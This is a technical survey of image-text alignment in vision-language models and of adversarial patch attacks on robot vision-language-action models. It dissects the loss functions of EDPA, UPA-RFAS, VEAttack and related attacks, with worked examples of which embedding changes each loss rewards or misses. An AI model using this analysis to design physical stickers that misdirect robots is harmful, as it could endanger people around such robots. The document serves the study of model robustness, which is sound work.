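Even whole-image alignment is looser than it sounds. *Mind the Gap* (2022) showed that CLIP's image vectors and caption vectors occupy two completely separate regions of their shared space. Researchers call this the modality gap. *On the Cone Effect and Modality Gap in Medical Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) measures it as the distance between the centres of the two groups:

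$$\|\Delta\|=\Big\|\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}v_i-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}t_i\Big\|$$

where the v_i and t_i are image and caption vectors scaled to length 1.

*Mind the Gap* attributes the gap between image and text embeddings to a "cone effect", in which a neural network's outputs fall within a narrow cone even when its weights are random and its inputs are noise. The image and text encoders therefore start with separate cones, and contrastive training preserves the gap between them. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists competing explanations that attribute the gap to the contrastive loss itself, too little training, or information bias in the training data.

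CLIP can rank the right caption first despite the gap between its image and text embeddings, and closing the gap doesn't necessarily help. In earlier experiments described in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026), moving the two groups of embeddings towards each other raised the contrastive loss at low temperatures. *Decipher the Modality Gap* reports that narrowing the gap after training may make a model worse at its tasks, and *Mind the Gap* found that widening it sometimes improved CLIP's performance.

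### Cosines at the language model's input

LVLMs have a gap of their own, between patch embeddings and word embeddings, and several groups have measured it.

Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *Too Late to Recall*, ran 1,000 ImageNet photographs through LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-1.5-13B and LLaVA-MORE. They sampled 10,000 patch embeddings per model and computed their cosine similarity to the language model's word embeddings. Kim, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Visual Information Processing in Multimodal LLMs*, trained a LLaVA model built on a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 and looked up the words closest to each patch.

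Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, connected a vision encoder to a far larger model, the text-only GLM-5.2 with 743 billion parameters, by training only a small projector. They too looked for each patch's closest word, after centring both vectors (subtracting the mean embedding). They then repeated the search with random vectors of the same lengths. Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *A More Word-like Image Tokenization for MLLMs*, compared patches with other patches and words with other words.

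| Measured by | Vectors compared | Cosine | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venhoff and colleagues | Patches with words in general (average, ignoring the sign) | 0.06 to 0.08 | About 0.012 for random directions in 4,096 dimensions |
| Kim, Ranjan and colleagues | Each patch with its closest words | About 0.1 for most patches | – |
| Lee, O'Neill and colleagues | Each patch with its closest word, after centring | 0.059 | 0.057 for random vectors |
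| Lee, O'Neill and colleagues | The mean image token with the mean text token | 0.02 | – |
| Lee, Jeong and colleagues | Patches of the same image with each other | 0.38 | 0.038 for words with each other |

The low average cosine between patches and words is the weakest evidence of misalignment in the table, though Venhoff and colleagues treat it as direct support. A perfectly aligned patch of a dog would be close to "dog" and perhaps a few related words, but far from the tens of thousands of others in the vocabulary, so its average would also be near zero. Words are certainly in the language model's space, yet their average cosine with each other is only 0.038. If anything, the patches' average of 0.06 to 0.08 is higher than chance, probably because all the patches, or all the words, share a component.

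Kim, Ranjan and colleagues found that the word closest to an image patch usually had nothing to do with the patch and was often a string such as "_status" or a pair of tab characters. Their cosine of 0.1 is hard to interpret by itself because the best of tens of thousands of candidates will always have a positive cosine. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues used random vectors for comparison and found that in GLM-5.2, a patch is hardly any closer to its best word than a random vector is to its own. This is the clearest evidence against input alignment, though it comes from one unusual model.

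### Readable meaning in the same vectors

The same model answers questions about images, so its patch embeddings must carry meaning in some form. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues trained a linear probe (a simple classifier) to tell object patches from background patches using only the projector's output. The probe scored 0.96 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Also using GLM-5.2's 78 layers raised the score by at most 0.03.

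Words can also be read from the patches with the logit lens or the Jacobian lens. The logit lens, the older method, compares a vector from any layer with the output layer's word vectors. On a photograph of a dog on grass, it labelled even the dog as "grass" in the early layers. The Jacobian lens calculates which direction in a given layer would most raise the final score of a word such as "dog", taking into account everything the remaining layers do. With this method, the dog's patches were labelled "dog" by layer 12, and in a separate test the lens distinguished dogs from cats from the first layer.

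In GLM-5.2, adding the "cat" direction to the image tokens of a dog raised "cat" above "dog" in at least 22 of 24 trials, while adding the output layer's own vector for "cat" changed at most one. The model therefore seems to represent a cat in an image with a different direction from the word's output vector. The same intervention almost never worked on three smaller Qwen3 models, even though they could answer questions about the images, so the finding may not hold for LVLMs in general.

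#### LatentLens

In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier researchers should have compared patches with contextual vectors instead of vocabulary embeddings, which are the same in every sentence. A word's vector becomes contextual as the sentence passes through the language model and the vector absorbs information from the words before it. LatentLens runs almost three million image captions through the language model, stores the contextual vectors from several layers, and finds the five closest to each patch. For a patch showing a clock, a close match might be "clocks" in "stone tower with gold clocks".

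GPT-5 then judged whether the retrieved words fitted the image. Averaged over 15 models and all the layers tested, 68% of visual tokens were interpretable with LatentLens, 32% with the input vocabulary and 24% with the logit lens. The standard was fairly generous because only one of five words had to fit, and that word could describe a related idea or something elsewhere in the image. However, GPT-5 agreed substantially with human annotators and applied the same standard to all three methods.

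Krojer and colleagues trained nine combinations of encoder and language model in the same way and found that the result for the input vocabulary varied greatly with the language model. With OLMo, an open language model, 34% to 62% of visual tokens were interpretable through the vocabulary from the input onwards, while with Qwen2 under 20% were in every layer. The near-random result for GLM-5.2 therefore doesn't hold for every LVLM.

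In November 2026 they added a correction. Raw cosines had understated the interpretability of three existing models, which had shown large drops in some layers. The drops came from "hub neighbours", a few text vectors that were closest to most patches whatever the image showed. Rescaling every dimension separately for images and text removed the hubs, and interpretability stayed at roughly 50% to 80%.

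#### EmbedLens

In *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026) returned to the input vocabulary with EmbedLens, a method that finds the closest words to a patch or to the centre of a cluster of patches. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, they identified "sink" visual tokens, which are nearly identical for every image, and "dead" ones, which are also repetitive and receive little attention. The remaining 60% or so are "alive" and carry information about the particular image.

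Deleting the dead tokens, about 30% of the total, raised the model's average benchmark score from 52.7 to 53.7, while deleting the same number of other tokens lowered it to 50.1. Any average over all patches therefore includes many patches the model does not need.

Even the informative patches rarely match the obvious word. Of the patches inside an annotated object, only about 2% retrieved the object's label at the input. *BASIC* (2025) describes replacing LLaVA-1.5's patch embeddings with the closest word embeddings and asking the model to describe the image. In its examples, the descriptions were less detailed but still highly consistent with the images. These results seem to conflict, but both could be right, because a patch can match a colour, a part or a synonym instead of the label, and a language model may need only a few correct words among hundreds to infer the scene.

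#### Where the gap comes from

*Process then Retrieve* (Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the gap arises because image patches carry more meaning than words do when they enter the language model. The researchers mainly studied PaliGemma-3B, a small vision-language model. The closest neighbours of a word embedding were mostly variants of the same word, while those of an image patch showing a blueberry were visually related patches. They conclude that the vision encoder has already done the processing for images that the language model's layers must still do for text.

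When they replaced selected patches with their closest words from the caption, the model paid more attention to those positions. They interpret this as the model giving words the extra processing that words need. The evidence is weak because they used 100 to 200 samples, chose the example patches by hand, and compared patches with other patches, which doesn't show how patches relate to words. Still, the idea fits what Krojer and colleagues found with a larger set of models.

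### How both sets of findings can hold

One explanation is that patches resemble words the language model has already processed. In LatentLens, patch embeddings at the input are often closest to text vectors from around layers 8 to 16, a pattern Krojer and colleagues call the Mid-Layer Leap. By the middle layers, the vector for "bowl" in "pick up the black bowl" also reflects that the bowl is black. A patch embedding contains similar context because the vision encoder has mixed information from the whole photograph into it. The text vector closest to a patch of the bowl may well be the processed "bowl" rather than the vocabulary entry.

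Fan and colleagues have independent evidence for this. Patch embeddings have much larger norms than word embeddings, so the updates from the first few layers barely change their direction. Scaling the patch embeddings down to a hundredth of their norm made the early layers transform them more, but the model then understood images less well. They also trained LLaVA with the patches inserted at layer 5 instead of at the input, and its average score rose slightly, from 52.7 to 53.3.

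Low cosines can also hide a correct ranking. Suppose every patch embedding contains a large component s that all image patches share, plus a small component that depends on the content. For a patch showing the bowl, let

$$z = 10\,s + b$$

where b is the direction of the word "bowl", s and b are perpendicular, and both have length 1. The cosine between the patch and "bowl" is 1/√101, or about 0.10, and for "plate", in a third perpendicular direction, it is 0. The best match is right even though the cosine looks negligible. Subtracting the shared component leaves b alone, and the cosine with "bowl" becomes 1.

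Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026) found something similar in Gemma 3 4B in *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*. They compared the words "apple" and "orange" with 100 photographs of each fruit, after subtracting one baseline from the words and another from the image patches. The cosine similarities between words and photographs varied erratically across layers and were sometimes negative, but in the early and late layers each word was reliably closer to photographs of its own fruit. In some middle layers, both words were closer to white noise than to any of the photographs, which didn't happen in another LVLM, InternVL 3 8B.

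They also did the reverse, optimising an image until its vectors in a given layer matched those of a word. When they targeted layer 1 and told GPT-5 to expect an animal, it recognised more than half of the resulting animals. Almost all the images for famous people failed, although this could be because the optimisation failed.

The choice of baseline also matters for the GLM-5.2 result. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues subtracted a single mean from both patches and words, which would not remove any component that only the patches share. If the shared component in the example above were 20 times the length of b instead of 10, the cosine with "bowl" would be 0.05, which is lower than the value they got for random vectors. Their test rules out a strong resemblance between patches and words, but it could have missed a weak one.

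### From the first layer to the last

Image and text tokens move closer together as they pass through the language model. In GLM-5.2, the cosine similarity between the mean image token and the mean text token rises from 0.02 at the input to 0.46 by layer 12 and 0.91 at layer 77. Any component that both groups acquire would raise this similarity, so the rise doesn't show that the groups have merged. They overlap only partly in the last layer, and Lee, O'Neill and colleagues could still largely tell them apart.

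The change is smaller for individual patches. In Fan and colleagues' experiments, the share of object patches that retrieved their label rose from about 2% at the input to about 10% after layer 7, and stayed there. Kim, Ranjan and colleagues found relevant words at the output, such as "tail" and "belly" for parts of a cat, but they picked these examples by hand.

Shanbhag and colleagues seem to disagree. They report that image tokens in PaliGemma-3B hardly change until the later layers. The cosine similarity between a token's vectors in successive layers was high throughout and fell to about 0.91 late in the model. But small changes can add up, since a cosine of 0.91 is a turn of about 24 degrees, and four such turns in the same direction would exceed a right angle.

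Their other evidence came from copying vectors from layers 2–4 into layers 15–17. Copying the image tokens' vectors barely affected the output, but copying the text tokens' vectors changed it drastically. They take this as proof that the image tokens stay almost the same. However, the late layers may no longer use much information from the image tokens, and the text tokens include the position that produces the answer, so overwriting those was bound to change the output more.

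In *The Hidden Evolution of Disguised Visual Context inside the VLM*, Suharitdamrong et al. (2026) trained several models under identical conditions and found a steadier pattern. When images enter at the input, as in LLaVA, text and image tokens both change smoothly from layer to layer. Text tokens change most in the early layers and image tokens in the later ones.

The layer at which the words take in information from the image matters for grounding. To find it, Venhoff and colleagues tested whether linear probes could identify the object in a photograph from the vectors of the question's tokens. In the three LLaVA models, the probes did poorly until the middle-to-late layers. They did well in every layer of Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which had far more training on images and text.

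LLaVA therefore grounds words in images with little input alignment, but the delay makes it worse at recalling facts. Venhoff and colleagues asked factual questions about objects in photographs, counting only objects that the model had correctly named. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 19% correctly, while its original language model, given the name in text, answered 30%. Gemma-3-12B scored 40% either way. They argue that LLaVA recognises the object too late to use the early layers that retrieve facts. Copying the original language model's early-layer outputs into the LLaVA models recovered 35% of the lost accuracy on average, compared with 16% when they copied them to random positions.

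Robot models also depend on image tokens early. *Look Before Acting* (2026) reports the effect of masking task-relevant image tokens in different layers of a VLA. Masking them in early layers substantially increased the error in the predicted action, while deeper layers used these tokens less. In two newer VLAs, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, a separate module generates the actions. According to *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026), this module receives the camera images and instruction only through the vectors that the vision-language model produces, so it inherits that model's grounding.

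### What a loss on input cosines can measure

An alignment loss computed at the language model's input, like the one Xu and colleagues use against robots, measures changes in input alignment. It doesn't measure grounding directly, and a clean model may have little input alignment to lose. None of the measurements above come from OpenVLA. The closest model measured is LLaVA-1.5-7B, which is also built on Llama 2. Its patch-word cosines are small and mostly reflect unrelated pairs.

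The average cosine is especially hard to interpret for an instruction. In "pick up the black bowl", only "black" and "bowl" describe something visible, so most of the pairs involve words such as "up" and "the". If OpenVLA has dead tokens as LLaVA does, many of the patches are also irrelevant. A drop in the average could come entirely from pairs that include these words or patches. A more informative test would be whether the bowl's patches are still closer to "bowl" than to "plate" after subtracting separate baselines from images and text.

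A loss can be a good attack objective even if it measures alignment poorly. Any change to the patch embeddings reaches the language model, whose attention matrices may respond strongly to it, so lowering a meaningless cosine similarity could destroy grounding by accident. The cosine similarity could also change a great deal along directions that the attention heads ignore, in which case the robot would still find the bowl. One way to test whether the words matter is to run the attack with an unrelated instruction in the loss. If it works equally well, its success doesn't depend on the match between this image and this text.

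## The losses, term by term

Xu and colleagues' attack on robot models, the Embedding Disruption Patch Attack (EDPA), combines two losses. The alignment loss compares image patches with the words of the instruction, and the patch contrastive loss compares clean image patches with attacked ones. Later attacks on robot models reuse these losses in altered forms, and several add a feature-deviation loss. The optimiser can make any change that raises the loss, whether or not it helps the attack, so it matters which changes raise each loss and which leave it unchanged.

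In the formulas below, p₁ to p_N are the clean image patch embeddings, p′₁ to p′_N are the attacked embeddings at the same positions, and w₁ to w_M are the instruction token embeddings. All lie in the language model's input space unless otherwise noted.

### EDPA's alignment loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}=\frac{1}{NM}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\big|\cos(p_i,w_j)-\cos(p'_i,w_j)\big|$$

For each pair of a patch and a word, the formula takes the change in cosine similarity and ignores its sign. It then averages over all the pairs. An image with 256 patches and an instruction with ten tokens give 2,560 of them. EDPA looks for the adversarial patch that makes this average as large as possible. (The October 2025 version of Xu and colleagues' paper prints this formula under the heading for the contrastive loss, and the contrastive formula under the heading for this one. The symbols and the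 surrounding text make clear which is which.)

A cosine can change by at most 2, so the loss lies between 0 and 2, but in practice it stays far below 2 because one patch can't be close to many unrelated words at once. If the M words are perpendicular to each other, the squares of a patch's cosines with them add up to at most 1, so the average absolute value of those cosines is at most 1/√M. Real word embeddings are nearly perpendicular on average, and the patch-word cosines measured in clean LVLMs are close to zero, so with ten words the maximum loss is roughly a third.

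Because the loss takes an absolute value, a patch that moves towards a word counts as much as one that moves away from it. The loss therefore measures any change in alignment, though its name suggests only damage.

The loss also captures only a small part of how an embedding can change. A patch's cosines with the words depend only on the part of its direction that lies in the subspace the words span. Ten words span at most ten of the 4,096 dimensions in OpenVLA's embeddings. A patch embedding can rotate freely within the remaining dimensions without changing the loss, as long as the part of its direction in the words' subspace stays the same.

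The average covers the whole image, so an attacker can't get a high value just by corrupting the patches under the sticker. EDPA's square sticker overlaps at most 25 of the 256 image patches, so those patches supply less than a tenth of the average. The rest has to come from patches outside the sticker, which the sticker can affect only through the encoder's attention layers.

### The patch contrastive loss

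$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{patch}}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\cos(p_i,p'_i)/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(\cos(p_i,p'_j)/\tau)}$$

This term is InfoNCE applied to positions within one image. For each clean patch embedding, the correct match among the N attacked embeddings is the one from the same position. EDPA raises this loss, whereas CLIP's training lowers a loss of the same form. The term doesn't use text. Xu and colleagues added it because some VLAs connect vision and language poorly, so disturbing that connection might not be enough to change what the robot does.

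The loss isn't zero on a clean image, and how far it can rise depends heavily on the temperature, τ. Suppose an image has 256 patches, and each has a cosine similarity of 0.38 with every other patch, the average that Lee, Jeong and colleagues measured. If the attack makes all the attacked embeddings identical, every candidate match scores the same and the loss is ln 256, or 5.55, at any temperature. At τ = 1, the clean loss is already 4.93, so the attack raises it by only about an eighth. At τ = 0.07, the clean loss is 0.04, and the same attack raises it by 5.5. Xu and colleagues' paper doesn't give the temperature they used.

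To push the loss above ln N, an attacker must make the clean embeddings resemble attacked embeddings from other positions more than those from their own positions, so erasing differences between embeddings isn't enough. No single position can contribute more than ln(1 + (N − 1)e^{2/τ}), which is 7.54 for 256 patches at τ = 1, and an image with more than two patches can't reach this maximum at every position at once.

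A plain surface such as a bare table top can produce dozens of patches with nearly identical embeddings. Swapping two of these patches therefore hardly changes the loss, but swapping one of them with a patch of the bowl changes it a great deal.

### Feature-deviation losses

A more direct approach is to measure how far each embedding has moved from where it was. Mei and colleagues' VEAttack, the encoder-only attack on LVLMs, maximises

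$$-\cos\big(f_V(v+\delta),\,f_V(v)\big)$$

where f_V gives the patch tokens that leave the vision encoder, before the projector. Mei and colleagues write this as a single cosine between two sets of tokens. Averaged over positions, it becomes

$$C=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\cos(p_i,p'_i)$$

with the p's now standing for encoder tokens. C is 1 on a clean image, and an attacker wants it as close to −1 as possible.

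Mei and colleagues preferred cosine to Euclidean distance because an attacker could increase Euclidean distance by changing a few dimensions a lot, and the projector might not be sensitive to those dimensions. Changing the direction of the whole vector seemed more likely to affect the projector's output. In their comparison, attacks using cosine distance did far more damage.

Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, use a distance anyway. Their attack, UPA-RFAS, is meant to work on robot models that the attacker has never had access to. One of its terms is the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute changes in every entry of the features:

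$$\mathcal{L}_1=\|f(v')-f(v)\|_1$$

Here f includes both the encoder and the projector. Unlike a cosine, this distance has no fixed upper limit and depends on the lengths of the embeddings. Doubling every embedding leaves all the cosine losses unchanged. Fan and colleagues' experiments with LLaVA showed that the lengths of patch embeddings affect how the language model processes them, so a loss made only of cosines can stay the same even when that processing changes.

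Pang, Feng and colleagues (2026) returned to cosine similarity in *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation*. Their attacker has access only to the "ancestor", the public vision-language model that a company fine-tuned to make its robot model. Their loss includes C, which they call the absolute term, computed after the projector. They chose this layer because the language model reads the projector's output directly, and because an attack on the encoder's output can change it in directions that the projector then weakens or removes.

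All of these losses are untargeted. An attacker can also push patch features toward a chosen target. *Replace-then-Perturb* (Jang, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) pushes them toward the features of an edited photograph in which one object has been replaced.

### A worked example

Two patches, two words and three dimensions are enough to show how the losses differ. Let

$$p_1=(1,0,0),\quad p_2=(0,1,0),\quad w_1=(0.6,0,0.8),\quad w_2=(0,0.6,0.8)$$

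and set the temperature to 1. All four vectors have length 1, so each cosine is just a dot product. Patch 1 has a cosine of 0.6 with word 1 and 0 with word 2, and patch 2 has the reverse. One could think of a bowl and a plate, each of which matches its own word.

An attacker could swap the two patch embeddings. The cosine of patch 1 with word 1 then falls from 0.6 to 0, and its cosine with word 2 rises from 0 to 0.6. Likewise, the cosine of patch 2 with word 2 falls to 0, and its cosine with word 1 rises to 0.6. All four cosines change by 0.6, so the alignment loss is 0.6. In the contrastive loss, the right option now has a cosine of 0 and the wrong one has a cosine of 1, so the loss is ln(1 + e), or 1.313.

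The attacker could instead move both patch embeddings to the same point, (0, 0, 1), or add the same vector, (−32, −32, 24)/41, to both. Adding this vector keeps both lengths at 1 and reflects each patch embedding across the plane that contains the two word embeddings.

| Change to the patches | Alignment loss | Contrastive loss | Mean own-position cosine (C) | Mean cosine with the words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
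| None | 0 | 0.313 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Swapped | 0.6 | 1.313 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Both moved to (0, 0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Both shifted by (−32, −32, 24)/41 | 0 | 0.313 | 0.22 | 0.3 |

When both patches move to (0, 0, 1), the alignment loss rises to 0.5 even though the average similarity between the patches and the words rises from 0.3 to 0.8. An attacker who reported only the loss could claim that the image disrupts the alignment when it actually matches its instruction better than before. A robot couldn't tell the bowl from the plate because the two patches are now identical, so the damage is to the visual features rather than to their match with the words.

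The contrastive loss is highest for the swap, even though the swap is the only attack in the table that keeps both original embeddings intact and only exchanges their positions. A robot using the swapped embeddings would presumably reach for the plate instead of the bowl, but a captioning model might well still write "a bowl and a plate". Moving both patches to one point permanently destroys information, yet its contrastive loss is about half that of the swap. A high contrastive loss therefore means that content no longer matches position, which can happen without any content being lost.

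The shared shift changes neither of EDPA's losses. It doesn't affect the alignment loss because it is perpendicular to both word vectors. Word vectors leave one of the three dimensions free in this example and thousands free in OpenVLA.

The contrastive loss fails for a different reason. The cosine of p₁ with its own attacked version falls from 1 to 0.22, and its cosine with the other attacked patch falls from 0 to −0.78. Both drop by 0.78, and the softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between cosines, so they don't change. In general, adding one vector s to every attacked embedding adds the same amount, p_i·s, to every dot product for patch i. If the embeddings' lengths also stay the same, the loss can't change. If s is very large, the lengths do change and all the attacked embeddings end up pointing nearly the same way, so the loss does change, approaching ln N.

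The shift lowers the own-position cosine from 1 to 0.22. But the cosine is 0 in both middle rows, so it can't distinguish moved content from erased content.

The choice between L1 and Euclidean distance also changes which change counts as largest. By Euclidean distance, each patch moves 1.41 in the swap, 1.41 in the move to a common point and 1.25 in the shared shift, so the shift is the smallest change. By L1 distance, the figures are 2, 2 and 2.15, so the shift is the largest. For the same Euclidean size, a change has a larger L1 size when it is spread over many entries. Maximising L1 distance, as Lu, Yu and colleagues' attack does, therefore favours spread-out changes. Their stated reason for using L1 is that it favours sparse changes, but that is the effect of penalising it.

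### How the attacks combine their losses

EDPA uses a weighted sum, averaged over many camera images:

$$\max_{\delta}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{patch}}+(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}\Big]$$

Xu and colleagues set α to 0.8 in their main experiments, so the contrastive loss has four times the weight of the alignment loss. Applying these weights directly to the worked example gives a sum of 0.25 for both the clean image and the shared shift, 0.65 for the common point and 1.17 for the swap.

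They normalise each loss using a running average of its recent values before weighting it, because the two losses have very different sizes. They say this lets α control the relative contributions accurately, but whether it does depends on the temperature, τ. Suppose the normalisation divides each loss by its running average. At τ = 1, the contrastive loss would start near 4.9 and reach only about 5.5 once all the embeddings had become identical, so its normalised value would barely change. The alignment loss starts from zero, so its normalised value would change a lot. The alignment loss could then influence the finished adversarial patch more than the contrastive loss, despite having a quarter of the weight. At a low temperature, the contrastive loss would dominate, in line with its larger weight.

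Pang and colleagues keep the contrastive loss, drop EDPA's alignment loss and add the own-position cosine. They write their loss as something to minimise, so the signs are the opposite of EDPA's:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{VIS}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\cos(p_i,p'_i)/\tau)}{\sum_{j}\exp(\cos(p_i,p'_j)/\tau)}+\lambda\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\cos(p_i,p'_i)$$

The first part is EDPA's contrastive loss with its sign reversed. Pang and colleagues added the second part, C, because the first is "insensitive to a uniform shift". With λ and τ both at 1, the loss in the worked example is 0.69 for the clean image, −0.09 for the shared shift, −0.69 for the common point and −1.31 for the swap. The shift now helps the attacker, although the swap still helps most.

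Pang and colleagues dropped the alignment loss because they expected it to add little. They argue that the public model's image and instruction embeddings are already poorly aligned on robot images, so EDPA effectively reduces to its contrastive loss. But EDPA's alignment loss counts changes in both directions, so it can still grow when the initial cosine similarity is near zero. The objection would be stronger if the loss could only push patches away from words. Poor initial alignment is a better argument against the claim that EDPA works by disrupting image-text alignment, since there was little alignment to disrupt. Pang and colleagues also describe EDPA's contrastive loss as acting before the projector, whereas Xu and colleagues define their patch embeddings as already projected into the language model's input space.

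### Comparing images instead of positions

UPA-RFAS has a contrastive loss with the same form as EDPA's, but it compares whole images. If z_b is the feature vector of clean image b and z′_b is that of its attacked version, the loss over a batch of B images is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}}=-\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\log\frac{\exp(\cos(z_b,z'_b)/\tau)}{\sum_{c=1}^{B}\exp(\cos(z_b,z'_c)/\tau)}$$

The loss is high when a clean scene resembles its own attacked version no more than it resembles another scene's attacked version. UPA-RFAS maximises this loss together with the L1 distance.

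Like EDPA's version, this loss measures only relative similarity, although Lu, Yu and colleagues describe it as pushing attacked features away from the clean ones. The limitation matters more here. They used batches of two images, so the worked example applies directly, with two scenes in place of two patches. The same adversarial patch appears in both scenes and probably shifts the features of both in a similar way, and the loss can miss such a shared shift completely.

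When the shared part is much larger than everything else, the two scenes become indistinguishable and the loss rises to ln 2 (0.693). To go higher, each scene would have to resemble the other more than itself, which would be hard to achieve with a single fixed square when the pairs of scenes are drawn at random. The realistic aim of this loss is therefore to make different scenes look alike to the model, and the L1 term has to account for any shift that leaves the differences between scenes intact.

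### Other ways of using the instruction

Yan, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *When Alignment Fails*, apply EDPA's alignment loss to an attack that changes the instruction as well as the image. The attack belongs to a suite of tests for robot models called VLA-Fool, and its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mis}}=\frac{1}{NM}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\big|\cos(p_i,w_j)-\cos(p'_i,w'_j)\big|$$

where the w′_j are the altered words. Yan and colleagues say that the loss combines misalignment with a second term for the deviation in the robot's actions, but their formula contains only the misalignment.

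The loss is harder to interpret when the words can change too. In the worked example, swapping only the two words gives a loss of 0.6, the same as swapping only the patches. Swapping both gives 0, because each new patch and its new word have the same cosine as the old pair. The two changes can cancel out, much as they did when Zhang, Yi and Sang altered an image and its caption without coordinating the changes. The formula also pairs each old word with the new word in the same position, so it only makes sense if the instruction keeps the same number of tokens. Replacing "bowl" with "dish" could also raise the loss without making the instruction less accurate.

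#### Pushing the sticker away from the instruction

UPA-RFAS uses the instruction in a way that has a definite direction. It averages the embeddings of the image patches that lie under the adversarial patch and scales the result to length 1, giving a single vector u. It then maximises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PSM}}=a\,\log\sum_{k=1}^{K}\exp(u\cdot q_k/\tau)-b\,(u\cdot t)$$

where t represents the whole instruction, the q_k represent probe phrases such as "pick up", "open" and "left", and a and b are weights. All of these vectors have length 1. PSM stands for Patch Semantic Misalignment.

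The first term rewards the attacker for moving u towards the probe phrases. It behaves like a soft maximum, so being close to one phrase is nearly as good as being close to several. With two phrases at cosines of 0.5 and 0 and a temperature of 0.1, the logarithm is 5.007, compared with 5 for the closer phrase alone. The second term rewards the attacker for moving u away from the instruction.

An attack that scores well under EDPA's alignment loss can score badly under PSM's instruction term. Suppose both patches of the worked example lie under the sticker and the instruction vector t is the average of the two words, scaled to length 1. On the clean image, the cosine between u and t is 0.47. Moving both patches to (0, 0, 1) raises it to 0.88. EDPA's loss rewards this move with a score of 0.5, but PSM's instruction term penalises it. The swap and the shared shift both leave the cosine at 0.47,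 so neither changes the instruction term.

The two terms partly conflict, because the attacker tries to get close to phrases like "pick up" and "place" while getting away from an instruction that may well contain them. Lu, Yu and colleagues suggest setting t to the average of the text vectors in the language model's last layer, but the patch embeddings come from the projector, so this would compare vectors leaving the language model with vectors entering it. Krojer and colleagues found that patch embeddings at the input resemble text from the middle layers, so comparing different layers isn't unreasonable, but a low cosine with the last layer may be weak evidence of a difference in meaning.

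#### Suppressing the evidence for a word

Pang and colleagues' other loss is probably the closest any of these attacks comes to targeting what the model recognises in the image. It works on the image tokens in an intermediate layer of the language model. From the instruction and the camera image, they derive a few probe words for the target object, its attributes and its location. They then apply the logit lens. The score of probe q at image token i is

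$$s_i(q)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\text{RMSNorm}(h_i)\cdot o_{q,k}$$

where h_i is the token's vector in that layer, RMSNorm is the model's usual rescaling before the output, and o_{q,1} to o_{q,K} are the output vectors for the word pieces of q. Averaging over the probes gives s_i, and a weighted average over the image gives a total S. The weights come from the clean image, so the tokens that originally showed the strongest evidence count most. The attack minimises

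$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IGS}}=\text{softplus}\!\left(\frac{S'-S+m}{\tau}\right)+\lambda\,\text{softplus}\!\left(\frac{S'-S_0}{\tau}\right)$$

where S and S′ are the clean and attacked totals, m is a margin, S₀ is a fixed low target and softplus(x) = ln(1 + eˣ). The first term pushes the evidence below its clean value, and the second pushes it below the target.

Unlike EDPA's alignment loss, this one has a sign, so making the bowl look more like a bowl worsens the attacker's objective. But because the weights stay fixed, the loss can't distinguish moving the evidence to another token from removing it. For example, if one token scores 4 for "bowl" and another scores 0, softmax at a temperature of 1 puts 98% of the weight on the first, and S is 3.93. If the attack swaps the two scores, S′ is 0.07, nearly the same as if both tokens scored 0.

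The loss also has the logit lens's difficulty with visual tokens. Pang and colleagues point out that the image tokens come before the instruction in the ancestor model, so the instruction can't influence them. It only determines which words the loss probes. The loss measures whether the image tokens still indicate a bowl, but a robot also has to connect that evidence to the word "bowl" in its instruction.

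#### Drawing attention to the sticker

UPA-RFAS has one more loss, based on attention. Its authors run the clean and attacked images through the language model and calculate how each instruction token divides its attention among the image tokens. They keep only the instruction tokens that paid the most attention to the image in the clean run, and compute the change in each image token's share. The loss to maximise is the average over those instruction tokens of

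$$d_{\text{in}}-\lambda\max(0,d_{\text{out}})-\max\big(0,\;m-(d_{\text{in}}-d_{\text{max}})\big)$$

where d_in is the total gain in share for image tokens under the sticker, d_out is the total gain for all the others, and d_max is the largest gain for any single token outside the sticker.

The middle term has less effect than it appears to. Attention shares always add up to 1, so the rest of the image loses whatever the sticker gains, and d_out is exactly −d_in. The middle term is therefore zero for any instruction token whose attention to the sticker has increased. The last term still requires the sticker's gain to exceed the largest gain elsewhere by a margin m.

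This loss is a closer measure of grounding than any cosine similarity at the input, but it measures only where the attention goes. It doesn't measure what information the words pick up there or whether that information changes the robot's next movement. It also requires the attention maps of the full language model, so an attacker with only an encoder and a projector can't compute it.

### Does the change reach the language model?

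Mei and colleagues' guarantee for a linear projector W is the first of two propositions. Let Z be the matrix of clean patch tokens and ΔZ the change that the attack makes to it. The projector's output then changes by ΔZ·W, and

$$\|\Delta Z\,W\|_F\;\ge\;\sigma_{\min}(W)\,\|\Delta Z\|_F$$

where ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of all squared entries and σ_min(W) is the smallest factor by which W can stretch a vector. The proof needs little more than that definition. W stretches every row of ΔZ by at least σ_min, so it stretches the whole matrix by at least σ_min.

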